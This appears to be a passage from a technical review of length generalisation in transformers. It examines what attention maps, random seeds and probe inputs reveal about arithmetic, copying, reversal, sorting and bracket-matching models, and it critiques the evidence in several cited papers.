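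Correct attention was also not enough for the model to add correctly. Carrying requires internal vectors that separate digit sums of 10 or more from smaller ones. After 500 passes, the model's vectors separated them clearly in the trained columns but often poorly in the other three. Someone reading only the attention maps would have concluded that the model had learned the procedure, even though it failed on four sums out of five.

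Kruthoff then trained the model from this stage on 500 six-digit sums. After 50 passes, it was 94% accurate on six digits and 97% on three. The overall size of the weights had changed by only 0.2%, which Kruthoff takes as a sign that the model reused parts it already had. That is plausible, but weights can change a great deal without changing their overall size. Repeating the experiment from the later, damaged model would better test whether the staircase helped.

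Adding 100 six-digit sums to the original 150,150 training examples also raised six-digit accuracy, to 93%, and made the staircases much clearer. In models with a causal mask, adding 500 such sums raised accuracy only to 59%. Neither result is length generalisation, because the training data included six-digit sums.

### Attention that improves while the loss stands still

Kruthoff judged the staircases by eye. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, tracked attention with a number that they could compare directly with the loss. Their main task gives the model 16 numbers between 1 and 16. The model has to output the first number and then the sum of each neighbouring pair, starting again from 0 at 17. For 3, 5, 16 the answer begins 3, 8, 4. A model with one layer and one head can solve this if each answer position attends to the one or two numbers it needs. Their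 attention progress measure is the share of attention that goes to these correct pairs of positions:

$$\text{APM}=\frac{G}{G+B}$$

$G$ is the sum of the absolute attention weights at the correct pairs, and $B$ is the same sum over all other pairs. Both use absolute values because the model has no softmax, so its weights can be negative. The measure would be about 0.08 if all the weights in the answer rows were equal, and it is 1 for a perfect map.

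The loss barely moved between steps 50 and 150, then dropped abruptly. The attention measure rose noticeably during that plateau, and climbed from near 0 to near 0.8 over the whole run. During the plateau, the model already got the first number right and filled most of the remaining answer with repeated tokens.

The task helps explain the delay. Knowing one number of a pair rules out only one of the 17 possible results, so attending to one correct position hardly lowers the loss. Most of the reduction comes when the model attends to both positions. Gopalani and Hu leave open why the attention map takes so long to learn.

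They also found that multiplying the weights at the correct positions by 10 from the start of training shortened the plateau, while multiplying them by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. When they took the embeddings (the vectors for tokens and positions) and the query and key matrices from a finished model, kept them fixed and trained everything else from scratch, the plateau disappeared. Doing the same with only the embeddings, or only the network after the attention step, made little difference. For this model, then, learning where to attend was the main obstacle.

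The order of events was harder to see in other tasks. Copying and reversing had only a very brief plateau, so attention had little time to improve before the loss fell.

These experiments do not test length generalisation, because the inputs always had 16 numbers. The model also used absolute position vectors, so one that scores 0.8 at length 16 could still attend only to the trained positions at length 32. Researchers could check this by computing the measure at both lengths, since the correct positions are known at every length. For a task like sorting, they would need a new set of correct pairs for each input.

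### Whether the model uses a new pattern and keeps it

When attention sharpens suddenly, the checkpoints before and after show roughly when the pattern formed, but not whether the model relies on it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with 154 published checkpoints per training run. In one task, the model reads a sequence of numbers ending in 8, 9, then the same sequence again up to the 8, and has to predict the 9.

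For each run, the researchers looked for the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the most probable. In the example they plot, the token's probability jumped from a very low value between the previous checkpoint and this one. Over the same interval, some heads changed from almost uniform attention to clear patterns. One attended to the previous token and another to the token to be copied, which are the two steps of an induction head.

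Baherwani and colleagues then ran the earlier checkpoint with attention maps from the later one. They tried one head at a time and selected the 16 that most raised the probability of the right token. With all 16 maps in place, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the improvement, although its weights were unchanged. The new maps therefore helped produce the new ability, which required several heads together.

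Baherwani and colleagues left many of the heads with the largest effects out of their plots to focus on heads with interpretable patterns. The omitted heads were shifting their attention towards the first token of the text. The checkpoints are also mostly 1,000 steps apart, too far to tell which of the two patterns formed first.

A small synthetic model allowed closer tracking. It read 16 random bits and had to output 16 more, each of which depended on whether three particular input bits contained an odd number of ones. The loss fell in jumps as the model learned one output bit after another. One jump, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, coincided with a sharp fall in the attention entropy of two heads. Their attention had been roughly uniform and was now concentrated on the correct positions for that bit. With other seeds, the model learned the bits in a different order and at different times.

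A missing pattern can also mislead, because a model with a flat attention map may still be able to learn a task. In another task, the model had to predict each row of cells from the previous row, using a rule that involved only neighbouring cells. With 512 cells per row, it had made no progress after 10,000 steps, and its attention map was flat. When Baherwani and colleagues raised the attention scores at the correct positions, the model began learning almost at once.

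Even a pattern that the model uses may not last. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which each symbol depends only on the one before. With 128 chains, induction heads formed after about 600 steps, and the models became better at predicting both these chains and new ones. Later, their error rose again on new chains but not on the training chains. Park and colleagues attribute this to competition between a solution that infers the chain from the current sequence and one that relies on remembered training chains. A researcher who had stopped soon after step 600 would have missed the later rise in error.

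That experiment used new chains as test inputs rather than longer sequences, but the outcome resembles the decline of Kruthoff's addition model. Some models trained on brackets also use heuristics temporarily during training, as discussed in a later section.

### Different seeds, different histories

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, examined how much the outcome depends on chance. (The first author is not the Zhou of the RASP-L conjecture.) They trained transformers to add numbers of up to 40 digits, written in reverse with labels on matching digits. Their best results came with FIRE, a relative encoding that learns a function of distance, scaled by the query's position in the text.

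Zhou and colleagues trained ten FIRE models on the same data in the same order, varying only the initial weights. All ten reached almost zero training loss and perfect accuracy at trained lengths, but their accuracy at longer lengths varied widely. The best model was more than 98% accurate on 100-digit sums. Zhou and colleagues then combined three sets of initial weights with five data orders. Results differed between data orders even with the same initial weights, though some initial weights did well with almost any order.

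Accuracy on longer sums also fluctuated during training, more with other encodings than with FIRE. In some runs it rose sharply while accuracy at trained lengths stayed the same, so the accuracy curve for trained lengths cannot show when a model begins to generalise.

Writing the digits in reverse produced a sharp improvement during training, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as the moment the model learns the right algorithm for addition. Their other results cast doubt on this. The same improvement occurred with all four encodings they compared, but with three of them, even the best of ten runs lost accuracy beyond 60 digits. We therefore can't tell from a sudden improvement at trained lengths whether the model's solution will work at 100 digits.

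Later work with many more seeds shows the variation more clearly. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that generalised well and one that did poorly. As models got wider or deeper, the share of successful runs mostly grew gradually. One-layer models never generalised at any width, although they were perfectly accurate at trained lengths.

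Accuracy on whole answers could exaggerate such a split, because one wrong digit makes the answer wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the largest loss on any single answer token, which changes smoothly with the model's predictions. The results still formed clusters.

When runs form two clusters, the mean score can be far from that of any run. If half the runs score 90% and half score 5%, the mean is 47.5%. Averaging training curves can also hide sudden improvements. If ten runs each improve suddenly but at different steps, their mean curve rises gradually.

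Baherwani and colleagues compared ten existing Pythia seeds at each of five sizes. On the repeated-sequence task, all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million eventually succeeded, but at different points in training. Larger models succeeded earlier on average, and some seeds of the smaller models never succeeded.

One run's history therefore shows that a sequence of events can happen, but gives little evidence of how often it does. If one seed in five generalises, five runs will all fail about a third of the time. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of about one in four, by the usual 5% standard. The comparisons of length generalisation across many seeds use accuracy and loss, so they do not show whether the runs that failed on 40-digit sums had different attention maps from the runs that succeeded.

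## Repeating the reading on inputs unlike the training data

A head or cursor may learn the right pattern during training but follow it only at the trained lengths. The most direct check is to take the same reading from the same model at a trained length and at several longer ones.

### Comparing maps of different sizes

Suppose a model has learned to reverse strings of up to 40 symbols. A researcher could test it at lengths 40, 42, 50, 80 and 150, with a few hundred random strings at each. Length 42 is useful because a sharp drop in accuracy just past the trained range points to untrained position vectors, whereas attention dilution and small counting errors lower accuracy gradually as strings get longer.

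The maps differ in size, so comparing them requires a common scale. The offset profile provides one for tasks with a fixed offset. For reversal, it is better to compare by task position, recording for each output symbol $k$ the attention weight on input position $n+1-k$, which holds the correct symbol. If attention goes wrong at the 41st output symbol at every length, the model probably relies on a count that ends at 40. If it goes wrong only in the last few symbols at every length, that suggests a problem with finishing the task.

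Three numbers summarise each length: the share of queries whose peak is on the right key, the average weight there, and exact-match accuracy, which counts an output as correct only if every token is right. Dilution can lower the average weight even when the pattern is still present. Fixing a rule in advance helps, such as counting the pattern as kept if at least 95% of queries peak on the right key.

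A model that generates its own output can also skip a symbol, which puts every later step one place off. Teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct output so far, lets the researcher judge the attention at each step separately. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) uses a string-matching algorithm to separate dropped digits from wrong ones in long additions. The dropped digits were mostly near the end of the answer, and the wrong digits were usually off by one.

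| Pattern | Output | What it suggests | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Right | The model may be applying the same rule at the new lengths | Rare inputs and still longer ones |
| Kept | Wrong | A later step fails, too little weight reaches the right key, or the output doesn't depend on this head | Peak weight, and the steps after attention |
| Lost | Right | Another head does the work, the alignment is wrong, or the answer is easy to guess | All the other heads, and the score from guessing |
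| Lost | Wrong | The solution may depend on trained lengths or positions | Whether attention stays pinned to a trained position |

After 500 passes through its training data, Kruthoff's addition model belonged in the second row because it showed a complete staircase but got four out of five sums wrong. The copying heads with absolute positions belong in the last row. Even in that row, the lost pattern may not have caused the wrong output, because unfamiliar vectors from an earlier layer could cause both. For a single-layer rotary head, the top row is weaker evidence, for the reason given in the section on offsets.

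Exact-match accuracy can fall with length even if nothing inside the model changes. In the error model of *AI-rithmetic* (2026), a current language model doing addition has an independent probability $p$ of error at each "close carry", a kind of column that makes up about a fifth of a typical sum, and gets all other columns right. With $n$ close carries, accuracy is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 2%, accuracy is 74% at 75 digits, where there are about 15 close carries, and 55% at 150 digits. This error model often matched the observed errors, although several language models made fewer mistakes at the final close carry.

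### String reversal at lengths 40 and 150

Ruoss and colleagues trained five-layer transformers to reverse binary strings of up to 40 symbols, comparing a standard relative encoding with a randomised version of it. For each training batch, the randomised method draws different numbers between 1 and 2,048, one for each token in a string, then sorts them and uses them as positions. Five tokens might get the positions 12, 340, 377, 1,205 and 1,960. The model has to rely on the order of the positions, and its training includes position numbers far above 150. The method depends on sorting. In a test with sine-wave encodings, the best reversal accuracy was 76% with sorting and 53% without it, where guessing gives 50%.

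At length 40, both models' attention maps contain a clear X, formed by the anti-diagonal that reversal requires and the main diagonal, along which positions attend to themselves or their neighbours. At length 150, the X is still visible in the model with randomised positions but breaks down in the model with standard ones.

Accuracy on 30 strings of each length was consistent with the attention maps. Both models scored 100% at length 40. At length 150, the randomised model scored 99.4% and the standard one 59.6%, which puts the randomised model in the first row of the table and the standard one in the last.

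These scores measure per-symbol accuracy. A model that predicted 29 of the 150 symbols correctly and chose the rest at random would also score about 59.6%. The 99.4% score means that about 27 of the 4,500 symbols were wrong. Those errors could all be in one string or spread across 27 of the 30 strings, so exact-match accuracy could be anywhere from 10% to 97%.

Ruoss and colleagues also compared the models' internal vectors at the two lengths by projecting them onto the two directions in which they varied most at length 40. With standard positions, the vectors from longer strings fell outside the region occupied by the length-40 vectors in layers 3 and 4, while with randomised positions the two sets overlapped in every layer. The later layers of the standard model were therefore receiving vectors unlike those from training, which may be why the X broke down.

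The maps come from one well-trained model of each kind. Over lengths 41 to 500, the best of 30 randomised runs averaged 95.1% on reversal, but the mean over seeds at the best learning rate was 77.1%. Ruoss and colleagues reported the best run because they wanted to know whether a design could solve the task at all. It is not known whether the X also persists in a typical run.

The method needs a maximum position chosen in advance. In *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) draw position values from a continuous range instead of a list of whole numbers. They also report better results at untrained lengths.

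Lee shows PRISM's attention maps for reversal at the same two lengths, after training on up to 40 symbols. The narrow attention paths at length 40 persist at length 150. Lee contrasts this with randomised encodings, which "fail to produce a coherent mode" according to the new caption Lee gives to the reprinted maps by Ruoss and colleagues. But according to the original caption, which is still on the figure, the randomised encodings keep the pattern and the standard ones lose it. The word "mode" doesn't fit either, because those models have no positional histogram.

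Lee also describes the method as feeding in fresh Gaussian noise that the model learns to ignore, but the method uses sorted positions and fails without the sorting. The two sets of maps are evidence that both designs can keep their attention pattern at length 150, but not that PRISM's is better.

### PRISM's histograms and accuracy

For addition with written-out steps, Lee trained PRISM on numbers of up to 10 digits and plotted a cursor's full histogram on longer sums. The histogram stays peaked around the digits that the model needs next. Unlike the mode plots, it also shows the spread. However, because of sharpening, the location of the peaks matters more than their narrowness. Computing the average distance $D$, introduced in the previous section, at each length would quantify what the plot shows.

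Lee counts an answer as correct only if every intermediate token, the final result and the end marker are right. By this measure, PRISM did much better than the comparison model on longer inputs. It is less clear how long those inputs could get, because the paper's introduction gives over 30 digits for addition and multiplication, while its discussion gives 20 digits for addition. The discussion also mentions reversing 100-symbol strings after training on 10 symbols, but the plotted reversal model had trained on up to 40, so 100 symbols is two and a half times its longest training length.

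Each accuracy figure averages a run's three best results on the test inputs themselves. A full run of 150,000 steps allows about 150 evaluations. If the true accuracy at some length were always 50%, averaging the best three evaluations, each on 1,000 examples, would give about 54% by chance. Real changes in accuracy during training can inflate the figure far more.

In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 400 million parameters on texts of 2,000 tokens and tested them at 4,000 to 8,000. With weight decay, results on the longer texts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then got worse. Without it, they peaked at 44,000 steps, but by the end of training the retrieval score had dropped to almost half its maximum. An average of the best checkpoints would hide such a decline. A fairer procedure for PRISM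 would be to choose the checkpoint using results at 15 digits, for example, and report its accuracy at 20 and 30.

The only comparison model was a transformer with absolute sine-wave positions, shifted at random during training. Lee justifies this choice by citing studies that Lee interprets as showing that most encodings did about as well as absolute ones. But in one of those studies, by Ruoss and colleagues, the best reversal runs scored 51% with sine waves, 62% with ALiBi and 95% with randomised relative positions. PRISM also contains a recurrent network, which the comparison model lacks. A control with the same recurrent network but no histogram would show how much the histogram adds.

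On SCAN and substring copying, PRISM's results on longer inputs also depended on the key cursors that Lee fixed by hand.

Lee did not test whether altering a histogram changed the output. If moving a cursor by one place during a reversal made the model skip a digit, that would be good evidence that the output depends on the cursor. Without such a test, the peak could be in the right place and the answer correct without one causing the other.

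### What long random inputs miss

Random long inputs are usually typical ones, so a model can pass thousands of random tests and still have a serious fault. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) describes such a fault in the Neural GPU, a 2015 network without attention that applies the same small set of filters as many times as the input has symbols. After training on 20-digit numbers, it added much longer random numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, with a single wrong digit counting as a failure. But it typically failed on binary sums in which a carry had to travel more than 20 columns.

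Random tests almost never include such a sum. A carry starts in a binary column where both digits are 1, which has probability 1/4, and passes through a column where exactly one digit is 1, which has probability 1/2. The probability that a carry starts in a given column and passes through the next 20 is

$$\frac14\cdot\left(\frac12\right)^{20}\approx\frac{1}{4{,}200{,}000}$$

A 100-digit sum has 80 columns where such a carry could start, so about 1 in 50,000 random sums contains one. A test of 10,000 sums would probably contain none.

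Training on long carries raised the limit but did not remove it. The training numbers had 20 digits, so a carry could travel at most 20 places, and the models then usually handled carries of 20 places but not 30. They had become limited by the length of the carries in training rather than by the length of the input.

Price and colleagues also trained a decimal addition model with 1,121 seeds and recorded the carry length at which each began to fail more than half the time. For 94% of the models, this length was 7 to 9 digits. For about 5.5%, it was at least 33, and the best model reached 112.

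Models can also fail on easy inputs. A multiplication model with an error rate below 1% on random 100-digit numbers got 2 × 2 right, but not when 99 zeros preceded each 2. With the same zero padding, one model failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits. Which pairs a model failed on depended on the seed, but every model failed on long carries.

A transformer with the same fault could show a perfect staircase in an attention map averaged over random sums. To find the fault, a researcher would have to compute the map separately for sums with long carries.

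Rare faults also occur at trained lengths. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) describes small transformers trained to judge whether a binary addition is correct, with 150 models for each number length. All of them passed strict checks on training and validation data, but 1 model at 8 bits, 10 at 10 bits and 44 at 12 bits made errors on the remaining inputs. No two of the faulty 10-bit models shared an error in the test set. A list of hard inputs collected from one model may therefore miss the faults of another.

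Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, test random and structured inputs separately. Their models are small controllers that read, write and move on a grid, trained to imitate each step of a correct calculation. One measure of length generalisation requires perfect results on ten random pairs of numbers. A stricter measure also requires perfect results on every pair in which each number is a single repeated digit, such as 999 + 111. After training on additions of up to 3 digits, several controllers reached the testing limit of 5,000 digits on both measures.

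Papazov and colleagues also constructed a controller for binary addition that reproduces every correct calculation up to 3 digits but stops too early on longer ones. It needs 14 internal states, while the correct controller needs 11. No amount of training data up to 3 digits could rule it out, although most of the trained controllers large enough to represent it still reached the limit. They proved that no algorithm can compute a safe testing length for all such controllers, much as Yang and colleagues did for transformers. Papazov's group therefore extracted explicit finite-state controllers from the trained models and proved these correct at every length. The proofs extend to the neural networks only under further assumptions, which the group checked by experiment.

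### Distance and length

A longer input usually adds new positions and also puts related tokens further apart. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, change only the distance and keep every sequence at 256 tokens. The model must remember the 10 tokens before one marker and write them out when it reaches a second marker. The markers were 15 to 25 tokens apart in training and up to 120 apart in testing.

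Models with RoPE, with ALiBi and with no positional encoding were all highly accurate at trained distances. Beyond those distances, models without an encoding did best and models with RoPE did worst. Untrained rotation angles, which explained some earlier failures of RoPE, can't be the cause here, because the training contexts were just as long and already contained pairs of tokens at all these distances. The tests differed from training in placing the right token at one of these distances.

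A head that had learned a separate offset for each trained delay would fail in this way, but Nevermann and Gros measured only accuracy. To test this, a researcher could plot attention while the model writes the copy, first by distance from the query and then by distance from the first marker. If the peak stays 25 to 35 tokens behind the query when the right token is 70 tokens back, the model has memorised distances. If the peak follows the first marker but gets weaker, the model finds the right place but doesn't attend to it strongly enough.

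When Nevermann and Gros widened the trained range from 0–5 to 0–50, models handled more untrained distances, but the gain was smaller than the increase in trained distances. The advantage of having no encoding disappeared in small models, some of which could not learn the task even at trained distances. The main results show the best of five runs, though the runs differed only slightly.

### Matched probes

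These failures suggest testing with inputs that differ from the training data in as few ways as possible. For a model trained on short inputs, four kinds of test cover most of the cases above.

| Probe | Example | What stays familiar | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long but easy | 2 + 2 with 40 zeros before each number | The calculation, which has no carries | Dependence on length or position |
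| Short but rare | 999 + 999 | The length | A shortcut that works on common inputs |
| Repeated tokens | Copying 011011011 | The length and positions | Matching by content |
| Shifted start | A short string after 60 filler tokens | The string and the distances within it | Dependence on absolute position |

Taking the attention map or histogram on each probe as well shows whether the pattern moved, weakened or stayed in the wrong place.

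Long but easy inputs have to be made on purpose. *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) reports that the simple sequences common in training became rare or absent in longer random test sets, so the longer tests were also harder. An ordinary attention model performed poorly on long sequences even when they were no more complex than the training data. A looped model, which applies the same layer repeatedly, did better. Padding with zeros is an imperfect probe because a long run of zeros may itself be unusual.

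*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) provides three sets of short but rare test sums for models trained to add two, three or four numbers below 1,000. One has the largest possible carry in every column, another has closely related numbers, and the third has sums next to a boundary such as 1,000. Models that scored above 97% on ordinary sums stayed fairly accurate, but did worse when there were more numbers to add, especially on the large carries and boundary sums. Lists of consecutive integers are a similar test for sorting, as the next section explains.

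A single failed probe may also have several causes. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) examines a small model that was trained on every two-digit addition and failed on three-digit ones. After its carrying was repaired, the model often got the leading part of the answer right but attached the wrong digits to it. A single accuracy figure would not have separated this problem from the carrying problem.

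Even large models have trouble copying text with repeated tokens. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked language models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to copy strings of two symbols with many repeated parts. All the models failed on a substantial share of the strings, although the strings fitted easily into their context. In a more controlled test, they built strings of 1,000 tokens by repeating a block of 4 to 10 tokens and then flipping some tokens at random. The more blocks stayed intact, the less often the models copied the string exactly.

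This is what we would expect from a model that copies by matching content, as induction heads do. Wen and colleagues support this explanation with attention patterns that focus on similar passages instead of the right positions. They also designed an encoding that gives each token a row and a column, with a new row after every line break. If the copy starts on a new line, the right token is a fixed number of columns away, however long the string is. One-layer models with this encoding copied perfectly at up to 1,000 times the training length. Without line breaks, the models no longer generalised to longer strings, so their learned rule depends on the layout of the text.

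Starting the string at a later position tests for position pinning without making the task longer. If a model trained on 40 positions reverses a 10-symbol string at positions 1 to 20 but fails when the same string starts at position 61, length can't be the problem. A rotary head's attention map should shift with the string, apart from any weight lost to the filler before it. In PRISM, a cursor that counts from the start of the string should reset there and trace the same path as before. If it keeps counting through the filler, it is tracking the token's position in the whole text, which may still work if its partner cursor does the same.

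## One task, several internal solutions

Two models can pass the same probes and still compute their answers differently. An attention map shows only part of each computation, because it leaves out what the value vectors carry and how later layers use the result.

### What an attention map leaves open

Suppose a model reads strings of 16 letters, each a or b, and has to accept those with at least eight a's. A head can spread its attention evenly and give every a the value 1 and every b the value 0. The head outputs the share of a's, and the model can accept the string if that share is at least one half. In another model, the value vectors also mark the first token, so the same even attention also outputs 1/16. A later network divides the share by this number to recover the count, and compares the count with 8.

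Both models have the same attention map, so nobody could tell them apart from the map alone. They also agree on every string of 16 letters, but on a string of 32 letters with ten a's, one rejects and the other accepts.

Different weights can also give the same map and the same outputs. In a head without rotary encoding, we can multiply all queries by an invertible matrix $M$ and all keys by the transpose of its inverse. The scores do not change:

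$$(Mq)^\top (M^{-\top}k)=q^\top k$$

These two heads have different weights, but we would hardly say they use different algorithms. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar point about whole networks, where changing the coordinates inside the model produces a formally different description of the same behaviour.

A key with a large attention weight, even 90%, adds almost nothing to the output if its value vector is close to zero. *LIG* (2026) criticises attention visualisations partly for this reason.

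In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), Wen, Liu and colleagues (not the Wen of the copying study in the previous section) trained a one-layer transformer to output each bracket of its input unchanged. The model reached more than 90% accuracy, although its head seemed to attend only to closing brackets, which doesn't help in copying an opening one. It could copy without attention because its residual connections carry each token's vector past the attention step.

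### Two ways to sort 16 numbers

*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) reports that models learned two different solutions to one task when only their random starting weights differed. The models read 16 different whole numbers, usually from a range such as 1 to 256, and write them out from smallest to largest. At each step, the model must find the next larger number in the input. The models had two layers with one head each, a causal mask and no positional encoding. All of them learned to sort 16 numbers perfectly, and training continued until the loss was close to zero.

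The researchers then removed the second attention layer from each trained model. Some models still sorted every list, while the others sorted almost none. Removing only the first attention layer made all of them fail. Gatmiry and colleagues call a model single-stage if it still works without the second attention layer and two-stage if it does not. On longer lists, the two-stage models stayed almost perfectly accurate and the single-stage models did not.

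The ablation test scores whole lists, so it hides partial success. Most two-stage models still chose correctly without the second layer when the next number was just one higher. Their dependence on that layer varied with the gap between neighbouring numbers in the sorted list.

The attention maps also differed. Gatmiry and colleagues counted the keys that received more than 0.04 of the attention. At the training length, the average was about 1.5 in both layers of the two-stage models and 3.6 in the first layer of the single-stage models. At eight times that length, the first-layer average rose to 3.1 in the two-stage models and 8.7 in the single-stage models. Attention in the second layer of the two-stage models spread out faster, reaching about six keys at 16 times the training length.

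In a single-stage model, the first layer usually attends most to the right number but also to several larger ones. Sometimes a larger number gets the most attention, and the model still outputs the right one. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that attention collects candidates and the later networks choose among them. If so, the location of the attention peak reflects only the first of these two steps.

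### Forcing the attention

Gatmiry and colleagues tested what each layer contributes in 23 two-stage models that sorted lists of 32 numbers between 1 and 512. They forced the models' attention onto a chosen number and recorded how often the output changed to that number. One version of the test changed the first layer's attention only along the path that bypasses the second layer, and the other changed the second layer's attention.

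With gaps of 1, either change could redirect the output, but success rates varied widely between seeds. Both worked on the same input in about 20% of cases. The direct path from the first layer lost influence as the gap grew and had almost none by a gap of 20. Forcing the second layer then worked nearly every time.

The first layer also affects where the second layer attends. With 250 as the current number, Gatmiry and colleagues forced the first layer to attend to larger numbers. The second layer's strongest attention usually fell between 250 and the forced number, and moved up as the forced number increased, levelling off at about 300. This pattern did not hold when the forced number was only slightly above 250.

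They interpret this as the first layer giving the second an upper limit for its search. At average gaps, the first layer attends most to the right number about 86% of the time, and the second about 99.5%. If the first layer does supply an upper limit, attending to a number that is slightly too large can still be useful, even though someone scoring that layer's map would count the other 14% as mistakes.

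### Why longer lists are more crowded

Even at the training length, single-stage models can't sort a shuffled run of consecutive integers, such as 40 to 55, though two-stage models can. Random training lists of 16 numbers almost never look like this, but lists drawn from the same range resemble it more as they get longer.

For a list of $K$ different numbers between 1 and $N$, the average gap between neighbours in sorted order is $(N+1)/(K+1)$. The chance that a given gap is exactly 1 is $K/N$, and the chance that three gaps in a row are all 1 is

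$$\frac{K(K-1)(K-2)}{N(N-1)(N-2)}$$

With numbers from 1 to 256, this gives the following values.

| Length of list | Average gap | Chance of a gap of 1 | Chance of three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% | 0.02% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% | 1.5% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% | 12% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

A training list of 16 numbers contains about one gap of 1 on average, so the training data includes plenty of isolated close pairs. Runs of several close numbers are much rarer, so a model that attends to three or four candidates at once gets little training on them. Accuracy at intermediate lengths is more informative than at length 256, where the list contains every number and the answer is always 1, 2, 3 and so on.

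Results from training on longer lists support this explanation. Single-stage models trained on 32 numbers got 89% of the steps right on fully consecutive lists, and those trained on 64 got all of them right. But long training lists contain few large gaps, and every model failed abruptly once a gap exceeded some limit, which was lower for models trained on longer lists.

Because the range of numbers is fixed, these tests cannot fully separate the effects of length and crowding. The failure on consecutive integers shows that crowding alone can break a single-stage model.

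The finding also depends on the architecture. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, the models generalised to longer lists whether or not they depended on the second layer, and even one-layer models did so. When four-layer models with one head per layer started with smaller weights in the later layers, 14 of 50 seeds depended only on the first attention layer, and those 14 failed on longer lists. The models that used more layers succeeded, but Gatmiry and colleagues did not find the same division of labour in them.

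Small changes to the scale of the starting weights were enough to change which solution the model learned. With numbers up to 128 and both layers starting at a scale of 0.01, 26 of 100 seeds produced the two-stage solution. Raising the second layer's scale to 0.013 led all of them to the two-stage solution, while raising only the first layer's to 0.012 led none of them to it. A larger range of numbers also favoured the two-stage solution, while wider vectors favoured the single-stage one. Gatmiry and colleagues conclude that models tend to use the second layer when the task is hard for their capacity.

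Two-stage models, which needed the second layer, still varied in how well they generalised when trained on fewer than 16 numbers, and none did so perfectly. Among those trained on only four numbers, the best reported predictor of accuracy at length 256 was how much attention the first layer paid to the input when the gap was 1 (correlation 0.77). So even when we know which kind of solution a model has, we still need to measure how well it carries out each part.

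### Finding the minimum reverses the result

A model that uses fewer layers can learn the more general procedure. Gatmiry and colleagues tested this by training the same architecture to output only the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, with repeats allowed. Some seeds again produced single-stage models and others two-stage ones, but this time the single-stage models did better on longer lists.

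Two-stage models did worse when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists. The smallest two of 16 random numbers from this range are about 240 apart on average, compared with about 16 for a list of 256. Single-stage models did better when many numbers were close to the minimum but had more trouble with repeated numbers.

Repeats are hard because the softmax adds up the attention on all copies. If the minimum has score $a_1$ and each of $n$ copies of the next number has score $a_2$, the minimum gets more weight than all the copies together only if

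$$a_1-a_2>\ln n$$

The minimum's score must lead by 2.8 when there are 16 copies and by 4.9 when there are 128. Gatmiry and colleagues hypothesise that the extra layer helps with this.

On a third task, making change by repeatedly subtracting the largest coin that fits, models that depended more on the second layer tended to generalise better to larger sets of coins. However, the relationship was weaker than for sorting, and the models did not form two clear groups. Whether using more layers helps or harms length generalisation therefore depends on which inputs each solution handles badly and whether those inputs become more common with length.

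### Bracket matching without a visible stack

Earlier work on bracket languages also gave reason not to expect one particular attention map. A standard program for checking brackets keeps a list called a stack. It adds each opening bracket to the stack and removes the latest one when a matching bracket closes it. After ( [ ] {, the stack contains ( and {, so the next closing bracket must be }. A stack-like attention head would attend to the last unmatched opening bracket, here {. Wen and colleagues recount that Ebrahimi and colleagues saw such maps in 2020.

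Wen and colleagues asked whether a correct model needs such a map. They analysed two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. Leaving aside the division by the total weight, a bracket $x$ contributes the following to a query $q$ in the second layer:

$$u_q(x)=e^{\text{score}(q,x)}\,W_V\,x$$

Now insert $\beta$ copies of a matched pair into a long string. This changes nothing about which brackets remain open, so the correct next bracket stays the same. But if each pair adds a vector $s$ to the original sum $v$, the attention output becomes $v+\beta s$. In their model, a normalisation step then rescales this vector to a fixed length:

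$$\frac{v+\beta s}{\lVert v+\beta s\rVert}$$

As $\beta$ grows, the result approaches $s/\lVert s\rVert$, and the information in $v$ about the last open bracket disappears. A model that is right at every length must therefore have $s=0$, which means that the contributions of a matched pair cancel. Since the value vectors do not depend on the query, the ratio of the two attention weights can't depend on it either. This gives the balance condition:

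$$\text{score}(q,\text{opening})-\text{score}(q,\text{closing})\ \text{is the same for every } q$$

Uniform attention meets this condition because the difference is always zero. If each closing bracket's value vector is the negative of its partner's, the matched pair in ( [ ] { cancels out and only the contributions of ( and { remain. The next network uses the depth information to pick out {, so the model predicts } correctly even though its attention map is flat. Wen and colleagues also trained models with attention fixed to be uniform, which reached more than 99% accuracy.

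Whether a flat attention map works at every length depends on where the normalisation happens. Uniform attention divides the sum by the number of tokens, so the contribution of a few unmatched brackets shrinks as the string grows. Normalising the attention output directly restores the size of that contribution. The usual GPT design adds the token's own vector before normalising, and this vector eventually outweighs the contribution. Wen and colleagues note that their guarantee for arbitrary lengths fails in this design.

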